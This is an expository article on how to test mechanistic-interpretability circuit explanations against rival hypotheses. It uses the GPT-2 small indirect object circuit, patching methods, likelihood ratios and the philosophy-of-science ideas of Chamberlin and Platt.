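# Testing circuit explanations of neural networks against rival hypotheses

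## Circuits, interventions and the indirect object example

A circuit explanation describes how a neural network produces some behaviour by identifying which of its internal parts matter, what each one computes, and how they combine. Such explanations come from mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside trained networks as well as their inputs and outputs. Engineers choose how a network trains, but training sets its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it does. Researchers therefore have to infer from experiments how the trained network works.

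Two different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, and even the same results across a set of experiments, so an explanation can fit all the measurements and still describe the wrong mechanism. To rule that out, researchers have to name the rival hypotheses (other mechanisms that would also produce the evidence) and find an experiment for which they and the favoured explanation predict different results. One of the most studied examples is a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described the circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* and proposed several of the tests that researchers have since debated.

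### Inside a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models in use. Text goes in as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the network predicts the next token. At each position in the sequence the network keeps a vector, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small, which at the start encodes only the token at that position and the position itself. This running vector is the residual stream. Each component of the network takes the stream as input, computes something from it and adds the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ as

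h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ,

where h_0 is the starting vector and the other terms are the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in each layer. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can ask what any single component contributed to it. (A rescaling step called layer normalisation complicates the sum a little, and the equation leaves it out.)

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value vector. It compares the query with the key at that position and at each earlier one to get attention weights, which add up to one. It then uses these weights to mix the corresponding values and adds the result to the stream at the query's position. Where a head attends, which depends on its queries and keys, is a separate question from what it copies from there, which depends on its values. MLP (multi-layer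 perceptron) layers transform the stream at each position separately, so they don't move information between positions.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) experiments on GPT-2 small, which it describes as having 12 layers of 12 heads and 124 million parameters. Researchers label each of the 144 heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

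After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The network then converts the logits into probabilities, so that a token whose logit is higher than another's by d is e^d times as probable.

A network's computation can be represented as a directed graph in which each component is a node and each route by which one component's output reaches another is an edge. A circuit is a subgraph that someone claims is responsible for a behaviour. Depending on the level of detail researchers choose, a node can be a whole layer, a single head, or a feature, meaning a structure in the activations that corresponds to a concept. Wang and colleagues defined a node as a head at a particular token position, so the same head can belong to the circuit at one position but not at the next.

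### The indirect object task

The network is given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and predicts the next word. That word should be "Mary", the indirect object. The wrong answer of interest is "John", the subject, which occurs twice. Wang and colleagues generated prompts like this from 15 templates, taking names from a list of 100 English first names and putting the two names in the opening clause in either order.

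They scored the network by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The mean probability of the right name was only 49%, because many other words can follow "gave a drink to". The logit difference ignores those words, so an explanation fitted to it explains only how well the network tells the two names apart.

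Wang and colleagues picked the task partly because a simple, readable algorithm solves it, which probably makes it easier to explain than most of what language models do. It has since become a standard test case. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes it because researchers have studied it extensively, and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) still uses the published groups of heads as its reference circuit.

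### Ablation and patching

A component's activation is its output on a given input. Researchers can read every activation in a network like GPT-2 small, and can overwrite any of them during a run to see how the logits change. Ablation overwrites an activation to remove the information it carries.

Zero ablation of head 9.9 at the last word of the prompt sets the head's output there to zero. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the head's usual output as a constant offset, so zeroing it can do damage that has nothing to do with names. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

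Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. The average keeps only what is constant across the set. If a head outputs names, for example, the average still indicates that a name is coming, but not which one. The choice of reference set therefore matters. Some name always occurs twice in the task's own prompts, so an average over them would still indicate that a name is repeated, which is the information the network needs for the task. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names ("When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to"). They averaged separately for each template to keep the grammatical role of each position fixed.

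Resampling ablation replaces a head's output with its output on another input drawn at random, such as a sentence about Alice and Bob. The network actually produces this value, which may not be true of an average, but the value also carries information from the other sentence into the run. The choice among the three ablations can change a circuit's score considerably.

Activation patching makes the same kind of replacement, but the researcher chooses the donor deliberately. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues recorded the outputs of four heads in layers 7 and 8 on a version of each prompt with the two names in the opening clause swapped, then inserted those outputs into the run on the original prompt. The mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so on average "John" now had the higher logit.

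A patched activation affects everything downstream of it, so the final change in the logits combines the effects of all those routes. Path patching confines the change to chosen routes. For example, to test whether head 9.9 acts on the logits directly or through later heads, the researcher first runs the network on the original sentence and on a donor sentence and stores all the activations. In another run on the original, 9.9 takes its donor value while every other head stays frozen at its original value, so the change can travel only through the residual stream and the MLP layers. The researcher saves the final residual stream from this run and inserts it in a last run on the original. The resulting change in the logit difference is the effect of the direct route. The researcher can also choose the query, key or value of another head as the end of the route, in which case the later layers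 recompute as usual.

### The published circuit

According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small finds the names so far (Mary, John, John), drops any name that occurs more than once, and outputs the one that remains. Their circuit assigns the three steps of this algorithm to 26 attention heads in seven classes. The table uses the example sentence, in which the word after the first "John" is "went".

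| Step | Class | Heads | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the repeated name | Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| | Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about "John" to "went" |
| | Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and pass on the position of the first "John" |
| Drop it | S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last word, attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
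| Output the other name | Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| | Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| | Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Do the name movers' job after an ablation of the name movers |

The researchers found the heads in roughly the reverse of this order, starting at the logits. They path-patched each head's direct route to the output at the last word, using donor activations from the three-name sentences. Only a few heads had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, and patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it.

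The first group put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the indirect object, which suggested that they copy the name they attend to. To check this separately from the task's sentences, Wang and colleagues computed what each head would output if all its attention fell on a given name, and counted how often that name was among the five highest logits. It was more than 95% of the time for the three name movers, against less than 20% for an average head. When the sign of the output was reversed, the two negative heads met the same criterion 98% of the time. It was unclear why a trained network would contain heads that lower the score of the right answer. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads hedge the prediction and so limit the loss from confident mistakes. *Copy Suppression* (2023) later studied them on ordinary text and explained them as lowering the score of a word that earlier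 layers already predict and that has appeared before in the text.

Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary". They reasoned that the cause had to be in the heads' queries, since their values seemed only to copy, and their keys at "Mary" come too early in the sentence to hold much information about the task. Path patching into the queries identified the four S-inhibition heads (S for subject). Patching all four shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". *Same behavior, different mechanism* used swap tests instead, on heads at the last position, and the smallest set that met its criterion for sufficiency was three of these four.

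What the S-inhibition heads pass on turned out to be less obvious than "not John". It could be the name to avoid or the place to avoid. Wang and colleagues built six sets of donor sentences that kept, scrambled or inverted the name information and kept or inverted the position information, and patched the four heads from each. The resulting logit differences came close to

2.31 × S_pos + 0.99 × S_tok,

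where each variable is 1 when the donor leaves that signal as it was and −1 when the donor inverts it, and S_tok is 0 when the name is random. The average error was 7% of the original logit difference. Position counts for more than twice as much as the name, so "drop the repeated name" is, inside the network, mostly "avoid that place in the sentence".

But the S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John" rather than the first, so some earlier head must have put the position there. Path patching into their values found four heads with a clear effect, and path patching into their keys added three weaker ones. Some of these, the duplicate token heads, attend from the second "John" to the first. The others attend to "went", as induction heads do. Induction heads are a known structure that continues repeated patterns by raising the score of B after A B … A. They need a previous token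 head to mark B as the token that followed A, and path patching into the induction heads' keys found two of those. When Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences with altered positions, they got at least 88% of the drop that patching the S-inhibition heads gives. With different names in the same positions, they got less than 8%. This is good evidence that the position signal comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. They did not investigate how an induction head produces such a signal, and they say that they left out several checks on both classes for lack of time.

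To see whether they had missed any copies of the name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once and expected the behaviour to suffer. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. For the last class, the "backup" heads, they kept the eight of these that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a cut-off they call arbitrary. Four of the eight resemble name movers, and the other four vary in what they do. For example, 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit. The "backup" class is therefore more a list of heads above a threshold than a group with one function.

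The circuit consists of 26 attention heads. The explanation gives the MLP layers no role, but they keep running in every test of the circuit, and ablating all of them after the first layer takes the logit difference to −1.1. The claim is therefore that these heads do the task given working MLPs.

### How much of the behaviour the circuit reproduces

To score a circuit C, Wang and colleagues run the network with every head outside C mean-ablated and take the average logit difference over the task's prompts, which they write F(C). F(M) is the same average for the full network. Faithfulness is the distance between the two,

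|F(M) − F(C)|,

and smaller is better. For the 26 heads the gap was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit alone reproduces 87% of the network's logit difference. The same circuit did badly on the hardest version of their test for missing parts.

The published versions of the work differ on some numbers. *Circuit Discovery* (Yao and Prakash, 2024), a set of course notes on the ICLR 2023 version, gives the same faithfulness figures: 0.46, 13%, 3.56 and 87%. However, the abstracts of *Interpretability in the Wild* on the ICLR and NeurIPS sites give a count of 28 heads in seven classes, while the full text lists 26. The figure of 28 is probably left over from an earlier draft.

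The paper gives inconsistent figures for the circuit's own logit difference. The 87% implies a value of about 3.10. However, an appendix table that records how the score changes as heads are removed from the circuit starts from 2.62 with nothing removed, which is 74% of the network's figure. Wang and colleagues do not reconcile the two, and later work quotes the 87%.

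## How a favoured explanation passes its own tests

The copying test, the path-patching results and the 87% score all agree with Wang and colleagues' account of the indirect object circuit. The strength of this evidence depends on what a different mechanism would have produced in the same experiments.

### Just-so stories

Critics use the term "just-so story" for an explanation that fits the facts but has faced no real test. The phrase comes from Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories* (1902), a children's book about how animals got their features, such as the leopard's spots. Kipling's daughter wanted the tales told "just so", in exactly the words she was used to.

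The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould used the phrase to criticise evolutionary explanations in 1978. A year later, in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) criticised what they called the adaptationist programme. On their account, biologists split an organism into separate traits and proposed a story about how natural selection had shaped each one. If a trait looked less than optimal, the biologists explained this as a trade-off with some other adaptation, so hardly any observation could count against the approach. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, Gould and Lewontin instead gave a central role to constraints, meaning that a trait may have its form because of how organisms develop or what the species evolved from.

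A circuit study can go wrong in the same way. Researchers split a network into heads and give each head a job that helps with the task. The rival hypothesis is that a head affects the task as a by-product of something it does on text in general. *Copy Suppression* explained the effect of the negative name movers as such a by-product.

Defenders of adaptationist explanations reply that every hypothesis is a story until someone tests it. For example, pregnancy sickness could be a by-product of hormones or an adaptation that protects the embryo from toxins and pathogens. The two hypotheses predict different patterns of food aversion, so a researcher can test them by examining the aversions. On this view, it matters little that someone composed the explanation after seeing the facts, as long as they then tested it on something they did not already know.

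### From a patching result to a named head

An ordinary workflow can produce a post-hoc narrative. A researcher patches every attention head in turn, ranks the heads by their effect on the logit difference, and selects the few that stand out. The researcher then looks at where those heads attend, thinks of a role that would explain it, and names the heads after that role. Finally, the researcher patches the named heads again, with the same kind of donor sentence and the same metric, and reports the drop in the logit difference as confirmation. This result was almost guaranteed, because the heads were selected for having that effect.

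Wang and colleagues worked in roughly this order, though at each stage they also ran experiments tailored to the role they had in mind. Some of those experiments could have refuted the hypothesis much more easily than others.

The explanation of the S-inhibition heads was fairly likely to pass its test. Wang and colleagues had singled out the four heads by path patching into the name movers' queries. They then patched all four into the same queries together, using activations from the same three-name sentences, and named the heads after the resulting shift of attention towards the first "John". A head's query can change its output only by changing where it attends, so any patch to the queries that lowers the score must move attention. Only the destination was uncertain, since attention could have moved to "store", for example, or spread over the whole sentence. The result is therefore some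 evidence for the heads' role, but less than a second experiment might seem to provide.

Wang and colleagues found that the more a name mover attended to a name, the more its output pointed towards that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples from the task's own sentences. The name movers also passed the copying test, which was harder because it didn't use those sentences and most heads fail it. The researchers also ran the duplicate token heads on sequences of random tokens, with no names or grammar, and they still attended strongly to an earlier occurrence of the current token. Heads that merely responded to the sentence pattern would probably not have done that.

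A name can also bring in assumptions from earlier work. Two of the circuit's induction heads continue repeated patterns on random sequences, but in the indirect object task they supply a pointer to a position, which no one would expect from the name.

### How much a matching result is worth

Some invented numbers show how little agreement can mean. Suppose that the favoured hypothesis gives a certain result a probability of 0.9, and a rival gives it 0.85. The researcher runs the experiment and gets the result. Bayes' rule says how far this should move the odds between the two:

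odds after = odds before × P(result | favoured) / P(result | rival).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Here it is 0.9/0.85, or about 1.06, so someone who began at even odds should give the favoured hypothesis a probability of 51%. If the result had a probability of only 0.1 under the rival, the ratio would be 9 and the same person should give the favoured hypothesis a probability of 90%.

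| Illustrative case | Rival gives the result 0.85 | Rival gives the result 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio if the result occurs | 1.06 | 9 |
| Favoured hypothesis, from even odds | 51% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio if it does not occur | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Favoured hypothesis, from even odds | 40% | 10% |

The lower half of the table shows that an experiment can raise confidence in the favoured hypothesis a lot only if it could also lower it a lot. An experiment that poses little risk to the hypothesis therefore can't provide much support for it.

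Repeating a weak test adds little evidence. Ten results with a likelihood ratio of 1.06 multiply to about 1.8, and it takes 39 of them to match a single result with a ratio of 9. This calculation assumes that the results are independent given the mechanism, but ten patching experiments on the same heads with the same donors are closer to one experiment run ten times.

One hypothesis about the S-inhibition heads is that they pass on the name to avoid, and another is that they pass on the position to avoid. Patching from a three-name donor can't separate these hypotheses. The donor has no repeated name, so patching from it removes both signals, and both hypotheses predict a drop in the logit difference. A donor that keeps the repeated name but inverts its position can separate them. The logit difference should stay high if only the name matters and turn strongly negative if only the position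 matters. Wang and colleagues fitted a formula that gives −1.32 for this donor. This rules out the name-only hypothesis, but the reversal is smaller than the position-only hypothesis predicts.

In practice nobody can assign exact probabilities to hypotheses about circuits, so the arithmetic is a guide to which experiments are worth running. The denominator can't be estimated until someone has described a rival mechanism well enough to derive predictions from it, which is why the biophysicist John Platt's method of strong inference starts with a list of alternatives.

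### Four claims from one experiment

Path patching head 9.9's direct route to the output lowers the logit difference. From a result like this, or a handful of them, readers often take away four claims:

- these parts matter for the behaviour;
- each part has the role that its name describes;
- together the parts run a particular algorithm;
- no other mechanism contributes.

Patching directly supports the claim that the parts matter, at least for these sentences, donors and score, but it doesn't establish what head 9.9 does. Patching the head could lower the score because the head normally copies "Mary", or because the donor value itself pushes up the wrong name. The copying test addresses this question. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish identifying a network's components from showing that they play well-defined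 causal roles in its behaviour.

Identifying the algorithm is a further step, because different procedures can produce the same outputs. Both "drop the repeated name and output the one that is left" and "find the name that occurs only once and copy it" give the correct name on every sentence in the task. A faithfulness score can't distinguish them, because it measures how well the 26 heads do the task, not how they do it. The evidence for the first procedure comes from the experiments on the S-inhibition heads. Williams and colleagues also recommend studying behaviour for this purpose, looking for edge cases and patterns of breakdown that would indicate one algorithm rather than another.

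Testing only the listed heads cannot show that nothing else contributes. When the name movers were ablated, backup heads took over their job. This result is consistent with the claim that the name movers matter in the intact network, but it shows that they are not the only heads able to do the job.

But two explanations are rivals only if they can't both be right. Williams and colleagues point out that mechanisms contain other mechanisms, as a firing neuron contains ion channels, and that scientists choose a level to suit their purpose. An explanation of the S-inhibition heads in terms of directions in the residual stream could therefore be true alongside the explanation in terms of heads.

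### Destroying transistors to explain Donkey Kong

Nobody has the correct explanation of a language model to check a proposed one against, and neuroscientists have the same problem with brains. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying standard neuroscience methods to a machine that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Other researchers had photographed the chip and reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 transistors, so Jonas and Kording could record from or disable any of them. They used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

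Jonas and Kording first did the equivalent of a brain lesion, which is also similar to ablating a head. They forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether the chip still drew a game's first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, 186 stopped just one, and 1,565 made no difference. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that aren't specific to any game. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to conclude from the 186 that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors.

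Recordings of the chip's activity also produced misleading results. Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a neuron's spike and plotted the spike rate against the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five they show is directly related to it. They suspect that the tuning reflects differences between stages of the game. Activity averaged over regions of the chip showed rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but the chip's rhythms were by-products of the computation. They also used Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps to predict another's future. It correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, but in the game Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction. A method that compresses all the activity into a few components did pick out the clock and the signal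 for reading or writing memory.

The analyses missed how the processor works. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then changes its internal state or writes something out. Engineers describe this in terms of registers, an arithmetic unit and the adders inside it, and no analysis recovered that organisation. The lesion experiments correctly identified which transistors mattered but led to the wrong conclusion about what they did.

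The comparison with circuit research is only partly fair. Jonas and Kording deliberately applied the methods naively, and simulated only the first ten seconds of each game. They say that the lesions would have meant more if they could have controlled which code the processor was running. Circuit researchers have some of this control, because the task's sentences vary little and the logit difference cancels much of the network's other activity. The warning applies most directly to ablating one component at a time and scoring a broad behaviour. A hypothesis made before the experiment would have helped Jonas and Kording more than additional data; they remark that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them.

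### Claims that no result could refute

Worries about such stories in machine learning predate the indirect object circuit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field's main obstacle was a lack of specific hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. Researchers often did not state what they would see if their hypothesis were false. The visual appeal of many methods made this worse, because a striking picture can make people feel they understand a network whether or not the picture is accurate.

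Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision. Many of the maps barely changed when researchers reset the network's weights, and many looked much like the output of a simple edge detector. People find edges meaningful, so the maps looked right regardless of what the network was doing.

Leavitt and Morcos also show how to strengthen a claim, using neurons that respond to one feature, such as curves. They start with "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how networks function. No result could contradict this, because "foundation" has no definite meaning. Predicting that such neurons exist is a little better, but they might exist without being important. Predicting that ablating them lowers accuracy is better still, though Leavitt and Morcos rate this as an average hypothesis. Their strong version predicts that, on inputs containing the feature,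 accuracy falls in proportion to the ablated neuron's selectivity. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that networks rely more on features spread across many neurons, which would be supported if removing a spread-out feature did more damage than removing single neurons.

By this standard, "ablating these heads lowers the logit difference" is an average hypothesis. It is falsifiable and causal, but it specifies neither the size of the effect nor a rival explanation.

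Six years later, in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) grant that causal and mechanistic work does better than the methods Leavitt and Morcos criticised, and rate its hypotheses as weakly to moderately falsifiable. But they argue that many mechanistic interpretations still fall short because an intervention on a proposed feature often changes several behaviours at once, the same intervention works on some inputs but not on similar ones, and several distinct features can appear to control the same behaviour with no principled way to choose between them.

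A made-up translation model illustrates the problem of choosing between explanations. In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the translation masculine could therefore detect either doctors or men, and no example like the training data can distinguish the two. The neuron would show that the model infers gender from profession only if it detects doctors.

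Most of Lee and colleagues' empirical evidence concerns sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as a small number of active features. For instance, researchers found that a feature for refusing requests, identified on chat-formatted text, did not carry over to ordinary web text. Lee and colleagues also rate four families of methods for falsifiability, reproducibility and predictive power, and none satisfies all three. Circuit analysis isn't one of the four, so their argument applies to the indirect object circuit by analogy, and how well it fits depends on which claim about the circuit is being considered.

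### What exploration is for

It is still reasonable to explore before forming a hypothesis, as long as researchers don't present the exploration as a test. Wang and colleagues had no particular heads to form hypotheses about until they had patched all of them and looked at the few that stood out. Leavitt and Morcos themselves call intuition an indispensable first step, and say that an interpretability method need not test a hypothesis directly if it suggests one that other methods can test.

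Wang and colleagues mostly avoid this. When they found the backup heads, they suggested that dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) had made GPT-2 robust to missing parts. This explanation is post hoc, but they call it a hypothesis and say it needs more work. They acknowledge that they did not check in the weights whether the duplicate token heads detect matching tokens or copy position information, and that they did not fully analyse the weights of the induction heads. They also say that they do not understand why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, or what the MLP layers contribute. They searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the full network behave differently, and reported a gap as large as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

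The explanation has a much better record than a just-so story would, and the omitted checks could go against it. But each of those checks concerns the role of a single class of heads, so the heads could pass them all even if the network combined their outputs by a different algorithm from the one Wang and colleagues proposed.

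## Writing down the claim and its rivals

Researchers can easily describe their favoured explanation in detail and leave its rivals vague. The advice to develop several explanations side by side is much older than neural networks, and so are some of the arguments about whether it works.

### Several hypotheses at once

In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), the geologist T. C. Chamberlin described how people with only one explanation adopt it too early and grow fond of it, as a parent does of a child. They then notice the facts that fit and overlook the others, until the theory looks overwhelmingly well established. Chamberlin called this the method of the ruling theory. It is better to treat the explanation as a working hypothesis, a tool for finding facts, but a single working hypothesis easily turns into a ruling theory. He therefore recommended developing every tenable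 explanation together, so that the investigator does not favour any one of them.

He also argued that each hypothesis suggests its own tests, so having several makes an investigation more thorough. Another of his reasons was that several causes may act at once. For example, different geologists attributed the basins of the Great Lakes to old river valleys with blocked outlets, to digging by glaciers, or to a downward bend in the earth's crust. Chamberlin thought that there was good evidence for all three and that none was enough alone, so the problem was to find out how much each had contributed. A geologist with only one of these hypotheses would probably have found evidence for it and stopped there.

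Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, asked why molecular biology and high-energy physics were advancing so much faster than other fields. His main answer was that their researchers systematically followed a few familiar steps:

1. Think of alternative hypotheses.
2. Design a crucial experiment, so that each possible outcome would rule out at least one of them, or come close to it.
3. Run the experiment carefully enough to get a clear outcome.
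4. Start again with narrower hypotheses about the possibilities that remain.

For example, after Watson and Crick proposed that DNA has two strands, biologists could ask whether the strands stay together or separate when a cell divides. Meselson and Stahl labelled the strands and showed that they separate. Platt thought that a conclusion was insecure unless it excluded something, and that a sequence of exclusions was the fastest way to explore the unknown. He also saw that when each scientist has only one hypothesis, disproving it is a defeat for somebody. He used Chamberlin's idea of holding several hypotheses to avoid this, because the conflict is then only between ideas.

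Platt also recommended asking which hypothesis each experiment disproves. If path patching head 9.9 lowers the logit difference, that disproves the hypothesis that the head's direct route to the output has no effect. This is a weak rival because it doesn't explain how the network does the task. Statisticians similarly disagree about whether to test a null hypothesis, often that there is no effect, or to compare several models. In *Revisiting Chamberlin*, Elliott and Brook (2007) consider Chamberlin's method particularly relevant to this dispute.

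### Objections to strong inference

O'Donohue and Buchanan (2001), in *The Weakness of Strong Inference*, raise several objections to Platt. One is that nobody can list every alternative, so ruling out all but one of the listed hypotheses doesn't prove the one that is left. Another is that "critical" experiments are logically inconclusive, because a hypothesis yields a prediction only in combination with other assumptions (the Quine–Duhem thesis). When the prediction fails, one of those assumptions may be at fault. For example, anyone who expected the indirect object behaviour to collapse without the name movers was also assuming that no backup heads would take over.

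Weber (2009), in *The Crux of Crucial Experiments*, replies that Duhem's arguments assume experimenters may reason only deductively. If they may also reason inductively, a well-controlled experiment can give them sufficient reason to prefer one hypothesis in a group. One way to do this is with likelihood ratios, which can take the auxiliary assumptions into account. Suppose a researcher had put the chance of other heads compensating almost fully for the name movers at 30%. Then a small drop has a probability of at least 0.3 even if the name movers are solely responsible for the behaviour in the intact network. No rival can give the small drop a probability above 1, so it can reduce the odds on the favoured hypothesis by a factor of 3.3 at most. A researcher who is unsure about an auxiliary assumption should therefore expect weaker evidence from the experiment, and may want to test the assumption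 first.

Other critics question whether the method is as effective as Platt claimed. McDonald (1992), in *Is strong inference really superior to simple inference?*, reviews an experiment in which people who ran strong tests were much less likely to get near the truth than people who ran simple tests of a false hypothesis. McDonald accepts that passing a test counts for something only if the test could have failed, but sees no logical basis for ranking one kind of falsifiable test above another in general. *Strong Inference: rationale or inspiration?*, an article on the influence of Platt's essay, reports that the essay has also been criticised for idealising the fields it uses as examples.

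These objections count more against Platt's claim to have a general recipe for fast progress than against writing down rivals. Researchers can still choose an experiment for which their hypotheses predict different results, and use the result to update the odds between them, while keeping some probability for a mechanism nobody has thought of. Chamberlin's version suits neural networks better than Platt's in one respect, because Chamberlin expected that several causes might survive testing and that researchers would have to measure each one's share, whereas Platt wanted each experiment to eliminate a hypothesis.

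### Causal relevance and causal role

A list of rivals is useful only if they are rivals to the claim that the researcher wants to make. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, use lessons from neuroscience to separate claims that are easy to run together. Theirs is a conceptual paper and reports no new experiments. It starts from the premise that every inference depends on how the researcher measured things. The results of activation patching, for instance, can change with the donor input and the score. Five principles follow:

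1. *Treat the object of explanation as a hypothesis.* Heads may not be the right units. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode the variables of a task from the remaining neurons after excluding the individually selective ones.
2. *Distinguish information that is present from information that the system uses.* Language models can encode linguistic properties that the task they were trained on doesn't need.
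3. *Distinguish causal relevance from causal role.* A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs.
4. *Distinguish the roles of components from their organisation.* Knowing what each part does leaves open how the parts depend on one another.
5. *Look for what stays the same across conditions, and reconsider the object of explanation.* Some circuit-level algorithms have stayed fairly constant across training and model sizes while the heads that carry them out changed.

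Most patching experiments on circuits establish causal relevance, but researchers are often tempted to infer a causal role from them. Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with zebra finches. Silencing a certain brain region immediately disrupts the birds' song, which suggests that the region produces the song. But when researchers permanently destroy the region, the birds eventually recover their song. Hu and colleagues think the sudden silencing disturbs downstream circuits, so its effect doesn't isolate what the region itself does.

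To find a component's causal role, Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation it performs and deriving predictions about where and when an intervention should have an effect, which downstream quantities should change and how, and which should stay roughly the same. In the indirect object circuit, the drop in the logit difference after patching the S-inhibition heads shows that they are relevant. The claim that their output steers the name movers away from a particular position is about their role, and it also implies that attention should move to a particular name and that changing the names without changing their positions should make no difference.

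Showing how the parts of a system are organised takes further experiments, which often compare several interventions. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, a motor area in both halves of its brain shows preparatory activity. When researchers briefly silenced the area on one side, its activity recovered quickly. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. The two results suggest that either side can maintain the activity and restore it in the other. Silencing only one side would not have shown where the recovery came from.

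### Stating a circuit claim

A circuit claim that someone could test in this way has four parts.

The claim should specify the network, the inputs and the score that measures the behaviour. For the indirect object circuit, the behaviour is GPT-2 small's tendency to predict the correct name over the repeated one on sentences from 15 templates, measured by the logit difference. Results on those templates are only weak evidence about other sentences.

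A circuit claim needs to say what each node represents. "The S-inhibition heads matter" is too weak. A better version is "at the last word, the output of these four heads encodes the position of the first 'John', and the name movers' queries use it", which names a variable, where the network holds it, and the components that use it.

Swapping in the heads' activations from a donor sentence should not change the score if the donor has the same value for the variable, however much the sentences differ otherwise. If the donor has a different value, the score should change in a direction, and preferably by an amount, that the researcher wrote down beforehand.

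**The rivals.** Each one needs an experiment for which it predicts something different.

*MIB* includes a formal version of the third part. A researcher writes the hypothesis as a causal model, a small program with named variables, and specifies which features of the network's activations correspond to each variable. The researcher then performs an interchange intervention, which sets a variable to the value it has on another input, in both the program and the network, and compares the two outputs. For example, the hypothesis might be that a language model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. The carry is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47. If the carry from the second sum replaces the carry from the first, the program outputs 32 instead of 42. A network that works this way should also output 32 when the researcher replaces the corresponding features with those from the second sum.

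With a method that learns which features to swap, the network matched the program 65% of the time in the best layer of Llama-3.1 and 35% in the best layer of Gemma-2. Both figures leave a lot unexplained, but they don't refute carrying, because the test also relies on the auxiliary assumption that the method found the right features. Either the models add in some other way, which researchers dispute, or that assumption is false, and we can't tell which from the scores.

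An interchange intervention may not distinguish a hypothesis from its rival if the donors are poorly chosen. *MIB* hypothesizes that a model answers a multiple-choice question by first working out the position of the right answer and then retrieving the letter at that position. Suppose the options are labeled A to D in the original question and P to S in the donor, and the right answer is third in the original and first in the donor. If the swapped features hold the position, the model should answer "A", the original question's first letter. If they hold the letter itself, it should answer "P". If both questions used the same letters, the prediction would be "A" either way.

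### Six kinds of rival

Most rivals to a circuit explanation fall under one of a few types. The table applies each of them to the indirect object circuit.

| Rival | What it would mean here | Experiment that separates it from the favoured account |
|---|---|---|
| A parallel path | Heads outside the claimed circuit also move "Mary" to the output | Disable the whole claimed path. The preference for "Mary" should vanish on the favoured account and partly survive on the rival |
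| A different role for the same component | Duplicate token heads mark any repeated word, whether or not the network should avoid it | Study the heads in a task where the repeated word helps to find the answer |
| A correlated variable | S-inhibition heads pass on the name "John" rather than its position | Patch from donors in which name and position point to different people |
| Another algorithm | The network picks the name that isn't the subject of the last clause, however often each name occurs | Use prompts where "Mary" also occurs twice, so that dropping repeated names leaves nobody |
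| A mixture across inputs | The network uses one mechanism when "Mary" comes first and another when "John" does | Score the two kinds of prompt separately and patch only within each kind |
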